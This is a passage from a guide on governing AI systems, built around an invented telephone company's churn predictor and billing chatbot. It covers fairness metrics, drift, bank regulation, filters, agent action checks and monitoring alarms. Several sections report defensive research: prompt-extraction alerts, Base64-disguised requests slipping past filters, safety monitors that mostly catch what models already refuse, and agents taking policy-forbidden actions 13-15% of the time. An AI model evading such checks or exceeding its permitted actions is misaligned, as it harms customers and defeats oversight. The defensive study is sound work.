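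IMDA therefore advises companies to choose a measure based on which mistakes matter most and whether a person reviews the decisions. For a hiring tool that should not miss good candidates, it suggests comparing true positive rates if someone reviews the recommendations, and precision if nobody does. The churn predictor passes both checks. But while a false positive in hiring is a mistake the employer wants to avoid, a false positive here gives a discount to a customer who was staying anyway, and younger customers get more of these discounts. The company wants to find customers who are about to leave, but customers would probably care more about who pays less.

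IMDA also separates algorithmic fairness, which compares decisions with recorded outcomes, from the ethical question of whether those outcomes are fair. For example, older customers might leave less often because they find it harder to switch. A company that used an accurate churn predictor to target discounts would then give them to the people with the most alternatives and charge the others full price. I think the company should ask whoever is responsible for its pricing policy whether that is fair, because making the predictor more accurate won't settle the question.

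### Fairness libraries

Three free toolkits calculate these measures. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, uses predictions, outcomes and group labels to compute any chosen measure for each group, along with the differences and ratios between groups. AI Fairness 360, from IBM, has more than 70 metrics. The AI Verify toolkit, from Singapore, tests fairness and robustness and explains what influenced a model's predictions.

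The summary figures from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 need careful reading because the toolkits calculate them differently. For the no-offer group, Fairlearn's "demographic parity ratio" is 0.75, the lowest rate divided by the highest. The AI Fairness 360 version, "disparate impact", requires the user to name the privileged group, and naming older customers by mistake would turn 0.75 into 1.33. Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, here about 0.03. AI Fairness 360's "average odds difference" is the mean of the two gaps, about −0.015. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so this mean can be zero for a predictor that is unequal on both rates.

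The AI Verify toolkit has ten fairness metrics, according to IMDA, but eight of them form four pairs in which each metric is 100% minus the other. For instance, a predictor that finds 80% of leavers misses 20%. The ten metrics therefore provide at most six separate measures. One of the six compares the number of offers in each group instead of the rate, which would make little sense for a company with twice as many younger customers as older ones.

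Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 can also reduce gaps, for example by reweighting the training data or setting a separate cut-off for each group. A separate cut-off means deliberately treating customers differently by age, so compliance should approve it first.

### Explaining an individual score

Suppose a customer asks why her neighbour got a discount and she didn't. A common way to explain a score is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and assign each input a share of the difference between her score and the average score.

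For example, a predictor might use only two inputs, a customer's complaints and the end date of her contract, and give her a score of 0.71 when the average is 0.19. With her complaints alone, the predicted score would be 0.31, and with the contract date alone, 0.41. Adding the complaints first raises the score by 0.12, and adding them second raises it by 0.30 (from 0.41 to 0.71). The Shapley value for complaints is the average of these two increases, 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the contract date, and the two values add up to 0.52, the full difference between her score and the average score. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts.

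These values explain the predictor's output, but they don't show that the customer would stay if the company dealt with her complaints. The company can still use them in an automated check that calculates them for every customer each month and raises an alarm if a forbidden input, or a close substitute for age such as the year the customer opened her account, often has one of the three largest values.

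### Drift

Three months is a long time to wait for bad news, so the company also compares the current scores with those at release. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which adds up one figure for each band:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Score | Share at release | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.043 |
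| 0.1 to 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(2.5) = 0.137 |

The total is about 0.18. Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.18 calls for a closer look. A price rise might have made more customers want to leave, in which case the predictor is working correctly. Or a fault might be counting every complaint twice. The PSI is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the inputs to find the cause.

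The PSI can also miss a serious problem. If a rival launches a much cheaper plan, many customers may start leaving even though their records haven't changed. Their scores stay the same and the PSI stays near zero, but the predictions are now wrong. The company can detect this only later, when it compares the predictions with actual departures.

The usual PSI thresholds do not adjust for sample size. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ old sample size + 1 ÷ new sample size). With three bands and 2,000 customers in each sample, that average is 0.002, so the company's 0.18 is a real shift. With ten bands and 100 customers in each sample, chance alone would produce an average of 0.18.

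### Where banks got these habits

Banks have used statistical scores to make decisions for decades, and their supervisors have set out a routine for checking the models behind those scores. In guidance issued in April 2011 and known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who had not built a model validate it, and compare its predictions with outcomes.

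On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains, and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, still emphasizes validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities, but it is much less strict. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Davis Polk points out that supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

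The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A bank's churn predictor would probably count, but a fixed rule that gave a discount to everyone whose contract ended this month would not. The billing chatbot would not count either, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

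That left a gap, and by June examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC published a framework for examiners that it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework bases risk on what a system can do rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible correction, since the April definition of a model would exclude the rules-based agent. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

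On 7 October 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued a single set of guidelines that applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions also have to account for risks from AI supplied by others, and that MAS will consult them in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027. Those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. These controls would include most of the checks described here.

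### What carries over to a chatbot

None of this binds a telephone company, but it could borrow the banks' habits for both of its systems. Some need more adaptation than others:

| Habit | Churn predictor | Billing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory | Record the version, training data and owner | Also record the supplier's model, the system instructions and the documents |
| Validate independently | A colleague can inspect the data and rebuild the model | Outsiders can test the application, but the supplier's training data are out of reach |
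| Compare with outcomes | Count departures after three months | Usually no outcome arrives, so a grader has to judge the reply |
| Watch for drift | Calculate the PSI | There is no score to sort into bands, so the company has to monitor the text itself |
| Revalidate after a change | The company decides when to retrain | The supplier may update the model on its own schedule |

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework, banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating, and their monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

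Fairness tests also apply to the chatbot if it makes decisions. Suppose the invented company lets it grant goodwill credits, small refunds that customers can request but aren't entitled to. One of the two kinds of test IMDA recommends is a parity test, which compares groups, as the company did with its age groups. This test requires enough customers in each group, a verified correct decision for every case, and a way to classify each reply as a yes or no, even one like "I've passed this to the team, who will see what they can do." If the chatbot's decisions are inconsistent, IMDA advises fixing that first.

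A company can run a changed-attribute test (IMDA calls it perturbation testing) without knowing the correct decisions. It writes 200 requests for credit and sends each one twice, with the customer mentioning being a student in one version and a pensioner in the other. If the decision changes in 16 of the 200 pairs, the flip rate is 8%. Some of that is noise, because the chatbot's decision might change in 9 of 200 pairs even when the two messages are identical. The direction of the changes is more informative. If the pensioner does worse in 13 of the 16 pairs and better in 3, the z-score used earlier to compare two versions is 10 ÷ √16, or 2.5. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

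In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Asenion combined the two ideas for MIND Interview, whose tool scores job candidates. Asenion created artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, then applied the four-fifths rule to their scores. A low ratio is much stronger evidence of bias here than in the churn example, because differences in the answers can't explain it.

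Changing an attribute works less well on the churn predictor. If age is not an input, changing a customer's age gives a flip rate of zero. Older customers still get fewer offers, because other inputs, such as how long they have held an account, vary with age. IMDA therefore recommends changing indirect clues too. In Singapore, "completed National Service" suggests that a job candidate is male and a citizen, even if a filter has removed his sex and nationality from the application. Testers should also try combinations, such as a woman who mentions caring for a child.

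A flip rate can miss bias in the wording. The chatbot might grant both credits but tell the pensioner that people her age often find bills confusing. A rule that checks only the decision would pass that reply, so a judge model or an employee has to read the reasons as well.

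## Filtering and monitoring the system after release

The invented company tested its new chatbot on about 1,500 cases before release. Customers will soon send it messages unlike any of those cases, so the company also needs controls on the live system. Filters work on one message or action at a time. Monitoring measures how often the chatbot goes wrong over weeks or months, which can reveal a gradual decline that nobody would notice in one conversation.

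### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a pattern rule in ordinary code. The invented company's card filter, for example, removes any 16-digit number. If the company's bill numbers also have 16 digits, the filter removes them, and the chatbot can't look up the bill. The company can reduce these errors by removing only numbers that pass the Luhn checksum, a calculation that card numbers pass and nine in ten other numbers fail.

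Like exact rules in grading, pattern rules miss anything without a fixed form. No pattern would have stopped the chatbot from telling a customer how much her flatmate owed, because the amount looked like any other. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based filter on a small set of hand-written cases, some designed to fool it. The filter caught 69% of the violations, and 73% of the cases it blocked were violations.

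A trained classifier gives each message a score, and the company blocks messages above a cut-off. When an attack gets through, IMDA advises looking up its score. If the attack scored 0.72 and the cut-off is 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 would have stopped it. If it scored 0.05, the classifier didn't recognise the attack, and the company probably needs an additional filter.

A lower cut-off also blocks more acceptable messages. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found that some, including Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma series, wrongly flagged safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. Project Moonshot uses Llama Guard 2 to grade test replies, where a false flag takes up a minute of a reviewer's time, but a false flag in a live filter stops a customer from getting an answer. *TRACE* also found that filters had trouble with harmful requests disguised by a code such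 as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits.

The most flexible filters are language models that read a written policy along with each message. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). A sample policy in *CourtGuard* (2026) lists violating content, such as medical advice without a disclaimer, and allowed content, such as general educational information. The model answers 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A company can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier.

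### Blocking, rewriting or handing over

The company also has to decide what to do with a flagged message. The invented company rewrites a message to remove a card number, because the customer's question still makes sense without it. It blocks a reply that contains another customer's details, because the person might still be identifiable without the name. If a customer has disputed her bill, the software hands the conversation to staff, as the refund rule requires.

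Handing the conversation to staff does the least harm when the filter is wrong, but it takes up their time. Blocking a reply takes the company almost no effort but can leave a customer with no way to get help. The invented company therefore includes a link for contacting staff whenever it blocks a reply.

### Compiling design documents into a filter

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, try to produce such filters automatically from the documents that developers write anyway. Their system works in five steps:

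1. A language model reads the product requirements, technical designs and code, and picks out the sentences that set a security rule. It sorts them into allowed inputs, forbidden inputs, allowed outputs and forbidden outputs, and another model checks the result.
2. The system adds examples from the documents. This produces a "policy tree" in which people can trace each rule to its source.
3. Software turns the tree into two prompts, one for checking inputs and one for checking outputs.
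4. Security engineers approve the prompts, edit them or send them back.
5. In the live system, a small language model reads the prompt and each message and returns a verdict with a reason. Other software then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

In one of the paper's examples, a filter for a human resources (HR) assistant allows the message "Update my address on Workday", blocks a message containing a street address because the address is personal data, and raises an alert when someone asks the assistant to reveal its instructions.

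Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on two of their company's own applications, the HR assistant and one for security staff. The system's extraction stage was the weaker of the two. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the requirements in the policies that security engineers had written for the HR application and 19% of those for the security application. No other model found more than 18% for either. A filter can't enforce a rule that the system never extracted, so engineers who review only the finished prompts could miss about half of the HR rules.

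For the live half, the researchers used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. The figures are the share of correct verdicts:

| Filter model | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that GPT-4o is still accurate enough to be useful as a first filter that blocks attacks and sends doubtful cases to people. But they don't report missed violations and wrongly blocked messages separately. If GPT-4o made both mistakes equally often, it would block more than a quarter of acceptable HR requests, and employees would soon stop using the assistant. The models tested are also old. Their method of tracing rules to their sources seems more valuable than the accuracy figures,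 and a company could use it with a better model.

### Independent tests of policy-reading models

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested newer models on 1,000 conversations. They wrote three policies for each one and asked the models to list every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven. This table shows how often the list was exactly right:

| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version), whole policy | The same, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | The same, one rule at a time |
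|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 39% | 47% | 54% | 48% |
| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or extra conditions | 2% | 42% | 35% | 52% |
| About 33 rules in made-up terminology | 0.2% | 8% | 13% | 12% |

A filter only has to decide whether to block a message, which is easier than naming every rule the message breaks. The answer key also came from majority votes by language models. Human experts agreed with the key on more than 90% of the samples they checked, but the remaining errors limit how well any model could score. Still, the fall from 39% to 2% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard performs poorly with a long policy full of exceptions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, without checking whether the rest of the conversation fitted.

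Checking one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a great deal, but a policy with 29 rules needs 29 calls to the model for every message. The invented company can use less computation for its refund rule, which has an exception for disputed bills. Ordinary code can look up whether the customer has disputed the bill and give the filter only the instruction that applies to her.

The wording of the policy can also affect a filter's verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning reversed some verdicts, and that the most sensitive model under one policy could be the least sensitive under another. A company should therefore rerun the filter's tests after any edit to the policy, even one that changes only the wording.

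Another problem is that filters and models tend to recognise the same attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four filters, including gpt-oss-safeguard. All four caught harmful requests more often when the model would have refused them anyway. Suppose a chatbot refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful requests. If a filter catches those 800 and 150 of the others, it catches 95% overall but only 75% of the requests that the chatbot didn't refuse. Companies should therefore test their filters mainly on harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

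### Listing what an application may do

Most filters look for what is forbidden. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a live filter at the ride-hailing company Uber that instead starts with a list of what the assistant is for. A language model drafts this allowlist from the assistant's code and product requirements. The filter then runs in shadow mode, recording its verdicts on live messages without blocking any, and the team adds legitimate requests that the list missed.

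To compare approaches, the team wrote a benchmark of about 2,200 messages for four kinds of assistant, including one for banking and one for travel. The same model did the filtering each time:

| Instructions to the filter | Correct verdicts | Bad messages approved |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Blocklist of forbidden requests | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| Allowlist, revised once after studying its errors | 95.9% | 4.7% |

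The blocklist caught 87% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests that were harmless but off topic, such as asking the banking assistant to book a flight. Using both lists was slightly less accurate than using the allowlist alone, and it raised the share of acceptable messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. However, the researchers labelled the messages according to the allowlist, so the test favours that approach. An allowlist also makes most sense for an assistant with a narrow purpose, like the invented company's billing chatbot.

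Choosing a model involved a different trade-off because Uber wanted an answer within 100 milliseconds. The fastest model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100%. A slower model let through 7% of attacks, compared with 15% for Qwen3, but took 150 milliseconds. Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for speed and fewer wrongly blocked customers, which is easier to justify for an assistant that gives information than for one that moves money.

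### Why most blocked messages can be acceptable

Wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable messages sounds harmless. Suppose the invented company's customers send a million messages, 1,000 of which break its rules, and a filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

| | Violations | Acceptable messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
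| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the messages the filter blocks are violations. The company would not have expected this if it had tested the filter on 1,000 violations and 1,000 acceptable messages. The filter would have blocked 950 of the violations and 10 of the acceptable messages, so about 99% of its blocks would have been correct.

For half of the blocked messages to be violations, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 1,050 acceptable messages. Many filters wrongly block far more. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of a new filter blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless real-world text queries. At those rates, the invented company's filter would wrongly block 37,000 to 50,000 messages. The rate was below 1% for messages that included images. Because the rate can vary this much with the type of message, a company has to measure it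 on its own traffic.

Running a filter in shadow mode, where it flags messages without blocking them, is a convenient way to estimate its false-flag rate, the share of acceptable messages it would wrongly block. Nearly all messages are acceptable, so the share of all messages it flags is close to that rate. In this example, the filter would flag 1.09% of all messages, against a true false-flag rate of 1%.

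The company can then add a more thorough but slower and more expensive filter that checks only the flagged messages, which make up 1% of the traffic. If this filter confirms 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false flags, the two together block about 900 violations and 500 acceptable messages. Compared with using the first filter alone, the company misses about 50 more violations but wrongly blocks about 9,500 fewer messages. The gain will be smaller if both filters make mistakes on the same wording.

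Missed violations are much harder to measure. The filter let through 989,060 messages, of which 50 are violations, so a random sample of 500 would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least one. The company has to estimate the catch rate by testing the filter on known violations.

### Checks on an agent's actions

If the hypothetical company lets its chatbot issue refunds, a filter that reads only text is no longer enough, because the chatbot can send a polite, accurate reply while paying the wrong account. The company could put limits on refunds in the system instructions, but Microsoft points out that the model reads those instructions in the same stream of text as customers' messages and retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written.

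*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how well instructions work in tasks that tempted an agent to break a policy. Claude Sonnet 5 took forbidden actions more than 98% of the time when it hadn't seen the policy, and 13% to 15% of the time when it had. Using a separate general-purpose model to approve each action was not clearly better, with failure rates of 10% to 17%. A model trained specifically for the job reduced the rate to about 8%, which would still be far too high for a refund agent.

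Ordinary code can do better when a rule depends on facts that software can look up. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open-source project from June 2026, defines eight points at which software can check an agent, including before and after the model runs and before and after the agent uses another program. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. Just before the agent sends a message, a short rule checks the recipient's address and blocks the message if the address is external. The rule checks only the address, so the agent's reasons for sending the message can't affect the result.

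According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* documentation, a check can return five verdicts. The invented company might use them like this:

| Action the chatbot requests | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €40 to the logged-in customer | Allow | The billing software pays |
| Refund €90, the customer's third refund this year | Warn | The software pays and records a warning |
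| Refund €400 | Escalate | An employee has to approve it |
| Refund a bill on someone else's account | Deny | The software refuses |
| Email a bill that shows a full card number | Transform | The software hides the number, then sends the bill |

A dishonest customer could get around the €100 limit by asking for four refunds of €100. Each check uses only the information supplied for that check, so the application has to include the customer's earlier refunds every time. The rule can then limit the total as well as each payment.

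These checks are separate from permissions, which determine what the agent's account can do. The invented company's billing software already returns only the logged-in customer's bills, and it should also refuse refunds to other accounts even if someone forgets to run the check. Microsoft explains that permissions aren't enough by themselves. An agent may need permission to post in a company chat, which is safe until it has read a confidential document. The chat software's permissions can't account for what the agent read earlier, but a check can if the application supplies that history.

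Microsoft (2026) reports that checks of this kind take under 0.1 milliseconds in its Agent Governance Toolkit, about a thousandth of the delay at Uber. If a check breaks, the toolkit denies the action. That is the right default for payments, but one faulty rule could stop every refund, so the invented company needs staff who can take over.

### Sampling live conversations

Filters and checks miss some violations, and companies can't write filters for failures they didn't expect. The invented company therefore has its judge model grade 500 randomly chosen conversations each week. In a normal week, the judge flags 2%. As with any judge model, this differs from the true failure rate, but the company can still use changes in it as an alarm if the judge makes mistakes at a steady rate. When the company replaces the judge, it has to measure the normal rate again.

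Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) describes a different kind of sampling in Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The feature selects the most informative live conversations for grading, which should find more failures for the same money. But the selected conversations are unusual by design, so their failure rate doesn't represent the service as a whole. A company that uses this feature still needs a random sample for its alarm.

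A random sample can also hide a problem in a small group of conversations. Suppose a tenth of the invented company's conversations are in its second language, and the violation rate in them rises from 2% to 6%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. Sampling 250 conversations in each language would make the change much easier to see, and the company can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each result by that language's share of conversations.

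### Setting an alarm

With 500 conversations a week and a normal violation rate of 2%, the company expects ten violations a week. That count varies by chance, so the company sets the alarm at 20. If the true rate stays at 2%, the alarm will go off about once every six years.

If the true rate rises to 3%, the company can expect to find 15 violations a week in the conversations it checks, which is still below the alarm threshold. The count will reach 20 or more by chance in about 12% of weeks, so the alarm will take about 1 ÷ 0.12, or eight weeks, to go off on average. The chance that it won't go off for three months is about one in five. If the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a week, the rise causes 200 extra violations a week, or about 1,600 in the eight weeks before the company notices.

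The company could set the alarm lower, grade more conversations or use a cumulative alarm, which keeps a running total. Each week the company adds the number of violations to the total and subtracts 12, which is between the 10 it normally expects and the 15 it wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 12.

| Week | Violations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
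| 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 13, alarm |

No week came near 20, so the ordinary alarm would have stayed silent. Over many such cases, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Alarm | False alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violations in 500 conversations | One in 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 17 violations in 500 conversations | One in 9 months | 3 weeks |
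| 59 violations in 2,000 conversations | One in 7 years | Under 2 weeks |
| Cumulative alarm, 500 conversations a week | One in 7 years | 5 weeks |

The cumulative alarm costs nothing extra, so the invented company might as well use it. It should also keep the ordinary alarm, which is simple to explain and reacts quickly to a large change. If the rate jumped to 6%, the ordinary alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week. Grading 2,000 conversations is the fastest way to detect a small rise, and the company can probably afford it with a cheap judge model.

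These alarms suit failures that the company tolerates at a low rate, such as vague answers about refunds, but a single leak of another customer's bill should set off the alarm.

### User reports and permanent tests

Customers notice failures that a judge model has no instructions to look for. The invented company puts a "report a problem" button under each reply and has its complaints staff label any complaint that involves the chatbot. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often the chatbot fails, because customers report rude replies more readily than convincing but wrong ones.

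Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot gave her a deadline of 28 February for a bill dated 31 January. The correct deadline, 30 days later, was 2 March. The company turns the incident into a test:

1. An employee copies the conversation, replaces the customer's details with invented ones and writes down the correct answer.
2. The team runs the test on the live chatbot to confirm that it fails. A test that passes hasn't reproduced the fault.
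3. The team adds variations, such as bills dated at the end of other months.
4. A developer has ordinary code calculate the date, and the team reruns the whole test set.
5. The new tests stay in the set for every later release.

A feature in Microsoft's Foundry converts records of live conversations into test sets, which saves some copying. A person still has to supply the correct answer, because the record contains the chatbot's incorrect response.

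### When to test again

Monitoring samples what customers happen to ask, so rare but serious cases may not appear for months. IMDA therefore also recommends repeating the release tests on three occasions:

| Occasion | What IMDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Run a small part of the original tests, more often where information goes out of date quickly |
| User feedback | Add tests for subjects that the original set missed |
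| Significant change to the application, such as a new model, new system instructions or a new feature | Repeat the same tests to see whether safety has changed |

At a scheduled review, the company should also check whether the tests are still correct. If it changes its refund period from 30 to 45 days, tests written for the old period will mark correct answers about it as wrong.

The hypothetical company can schedule reviews and read complaints, but it doesn't always know when the model has changed, because the supplier runs the model on its own computers and may update it under the same name. A new version can be better on average and still handle refunds worse. The filter and the judge model may also come from suppliers and can change in the same way.

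The company can ask for a fixed, dated version of each model and record which version answered every conversation. It should also write a notice period into the contract, since suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. It can run the same 200 refund questions every night and compare the results with the previous night's. Suppose 12 questions newly fail and 2 newly pass. A split at least this uneven happens by chance about 1% of the time. Nightly tests would therefore produce three or four false alarms a year, so the team runs the questions again before it calls the supplier.

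If the second run confirms the fall, the company can return to the earlier version, provided the supplier still offers it. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the company can switch to another supplier's model that it has already tested with the chatbot. Without a tested alternative, its only quick remedy is to send refund questions to staff.

### Microsoft's 2026 governance design

Large companies have many such systems, and each team may build its own filters and logs. Microsoft proposes a common arrangement. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes its four functions, which are policy, control, visibility and proof. They apply across nine areas: policy, data, models, observability (recording what a system does), evaluations, security, identity and access, audit and compliance, and agents. Microsoft's own documents show which products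 do the work. They fit the four functions roughly like this:

| Function | Microsoft's tools | Example from the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Azure Policy restricts which models staff can deploy; ASSERT generates tests from written requirements | Only two approved models may run the chatbot |
| Control | Agent Control Specification checks actions; Foundry filters look for sensitive data, unsupported answers and hidden instructions | Refunds above €100 wait for an employee |
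| Visibility | Foundry records the steps of each conversation and grades a sample | The weekly violation rate and its alarm |
| Proof | Logs record each decision; Purview retains or deletes stored conversations | An auditor can find out who approved a €400 refund |

ASSERT is an open-source testing framework that Microsoft announced alongside the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft recommends running it to find where an agent breaks policy, adding checks at those points, and running it again to confirm that the agent has improved. The records then supply new tests. The invented company follows the same cycle by hand.

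Because the rules sit outside the agent, a security team can write the €100 limit once and apply it to agents that developers built with different software. Microsoft's guidance on Azure Policy applies the same idea to models. The platform enforces the approved list, so compliance doesn't depend on developers reading it. Both ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification work outside Microsoft's cloud, so a company can adopt them without buying Microsoft's cloud services.

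There is less evidence that the whole design works. Microsoft's announcement includes endorsements from partners such as KPMG and IBM, but no figures for how many failures the tools prevent or how many acceptable actions they block. The documentation still describes the Agent Control Specification as a preview whose details may change, and several of the Foundry features were previews in June 2026. A company that adopts them early should keep its rules and test sets in a form it can move to other tools.

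### Delay and stored conversations

Every filter that can block a message makes the customer wait. At Uber's speed, one filter on the input and another on the reply add about a fifth of a second, which few people would notice. But many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it. An output filter that needs the complete reply may leave the customer looking at an empty screen for several seconds, while one that checks the text in pieces may detect a violation after the customer has read half the reply. The invented company could show ordinary answers as the model writes them and hold back only replies that draw on account data.

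Monitoring also requires the company to store conversations, and billing conversations contain a lot of personal information. By default, the Agent Control Specification's logs leave out prompts, replies and personal data, and record only details such as the decision, the rule and the time taken. A reviewer could use such a log to confirm that the software refused a refund on 3 March, but couldn't judge whether the refusal was fair without seeing what the customer asked for.

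A company therefore has to keep some full conversations and decide for how long. Microsoft advises setting rules that keep what the company needs and delete the rest. The invented company first planned to delete conversations after 30 days, but a customer who received the wrong refund deadline may find out only when the company rejects her claim, more than 30 days after the bill. By then, the company would have deleted the conversation. It now keeps all conversations for 90 days and limits access to the staff who handle complaints and tests. After that, it keeps only the weekly totals and the anonymised test cases.

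## Gaps between written frameworks and working controls

The invented company has a refund rule, a release gate and a weekly alarm, and it knows who runs each of them. It is hard to find out how many real companies have done the same, because they usually publish their principles on their websites but keep the records of their controls private.

### What companies disclose

The broadest count comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Ten investors managing a combined $1.2 trillion support the project and can nominate companies for it. The researchers otherwise favoured large companies and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers. A language model read each company's public reports, policies and web pages, and recorded a practice only where the text stated it explicitly. Staff checked at least 10%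 of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Ability to trace an AI system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
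| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

About 1,300 companies report a strategy, while about 80 report a register. In an earlier sample from the same foundation, 71% of the companies with a strategy named ethical principles, according to Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*.

These figures measure only what companies disclose about their practices. The invented company records every version of its chatbot but doesn't publish the records, so it would have counted among the 97.3% with no evidence of a register. Publishing a strategy may also please a real bank's investors, but the bank has little to gain from publishing a list of its models.

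Secrecy is a weaker excuse for some of the other rows, since a company can state in one sentence of its annual report that people oversee its AI systems without revealing anything useful to competitors. Yet of the 836 companies that reported any AI impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight. Reporting also varied with company size. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4% reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion.

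### What supervisors and auditors found

Supervisors can ask for records that companies don't publish. In 2024 Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, reviewed 23 financial firms and found that nearly half had no written policy that considered bias or fairness to consumers.

A later Australian review dealt more with whether controls work. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined AI use at a selected group of large institutions. APRA (2026) warned in a letter to the industry on 30 April that governance, risk management and assurance (independent evidence that controls work) were not keeping pace with adoption. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* quotes APRA's criticism of firms for relying on "point in time and sample-based assurance methods", which the regulator considered unsuitable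 for models that change and degrade. For example, a review of the invented chatbot every January wouldn't catch a refund page that went out of date in March until the following year.

APRA also found that many firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge AI risks, according to Reuters' *Australia calls for stronger AI risk controls at financial firms* (2026). This weakens any control that depends on a senior person's approval, because a director who has never heard of a false-flag rate won't ask about it.

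ASIC echoed the letter a week later, as Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance* notes. In November, Wood (2026) reported in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* that APRA's John Lonsdale thought two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated. APRA's review is better evidence of what happens inside companies than public disclosures are. But APRA selected the institutions, and all of them were large, so the findings may not hold for smaller firms.

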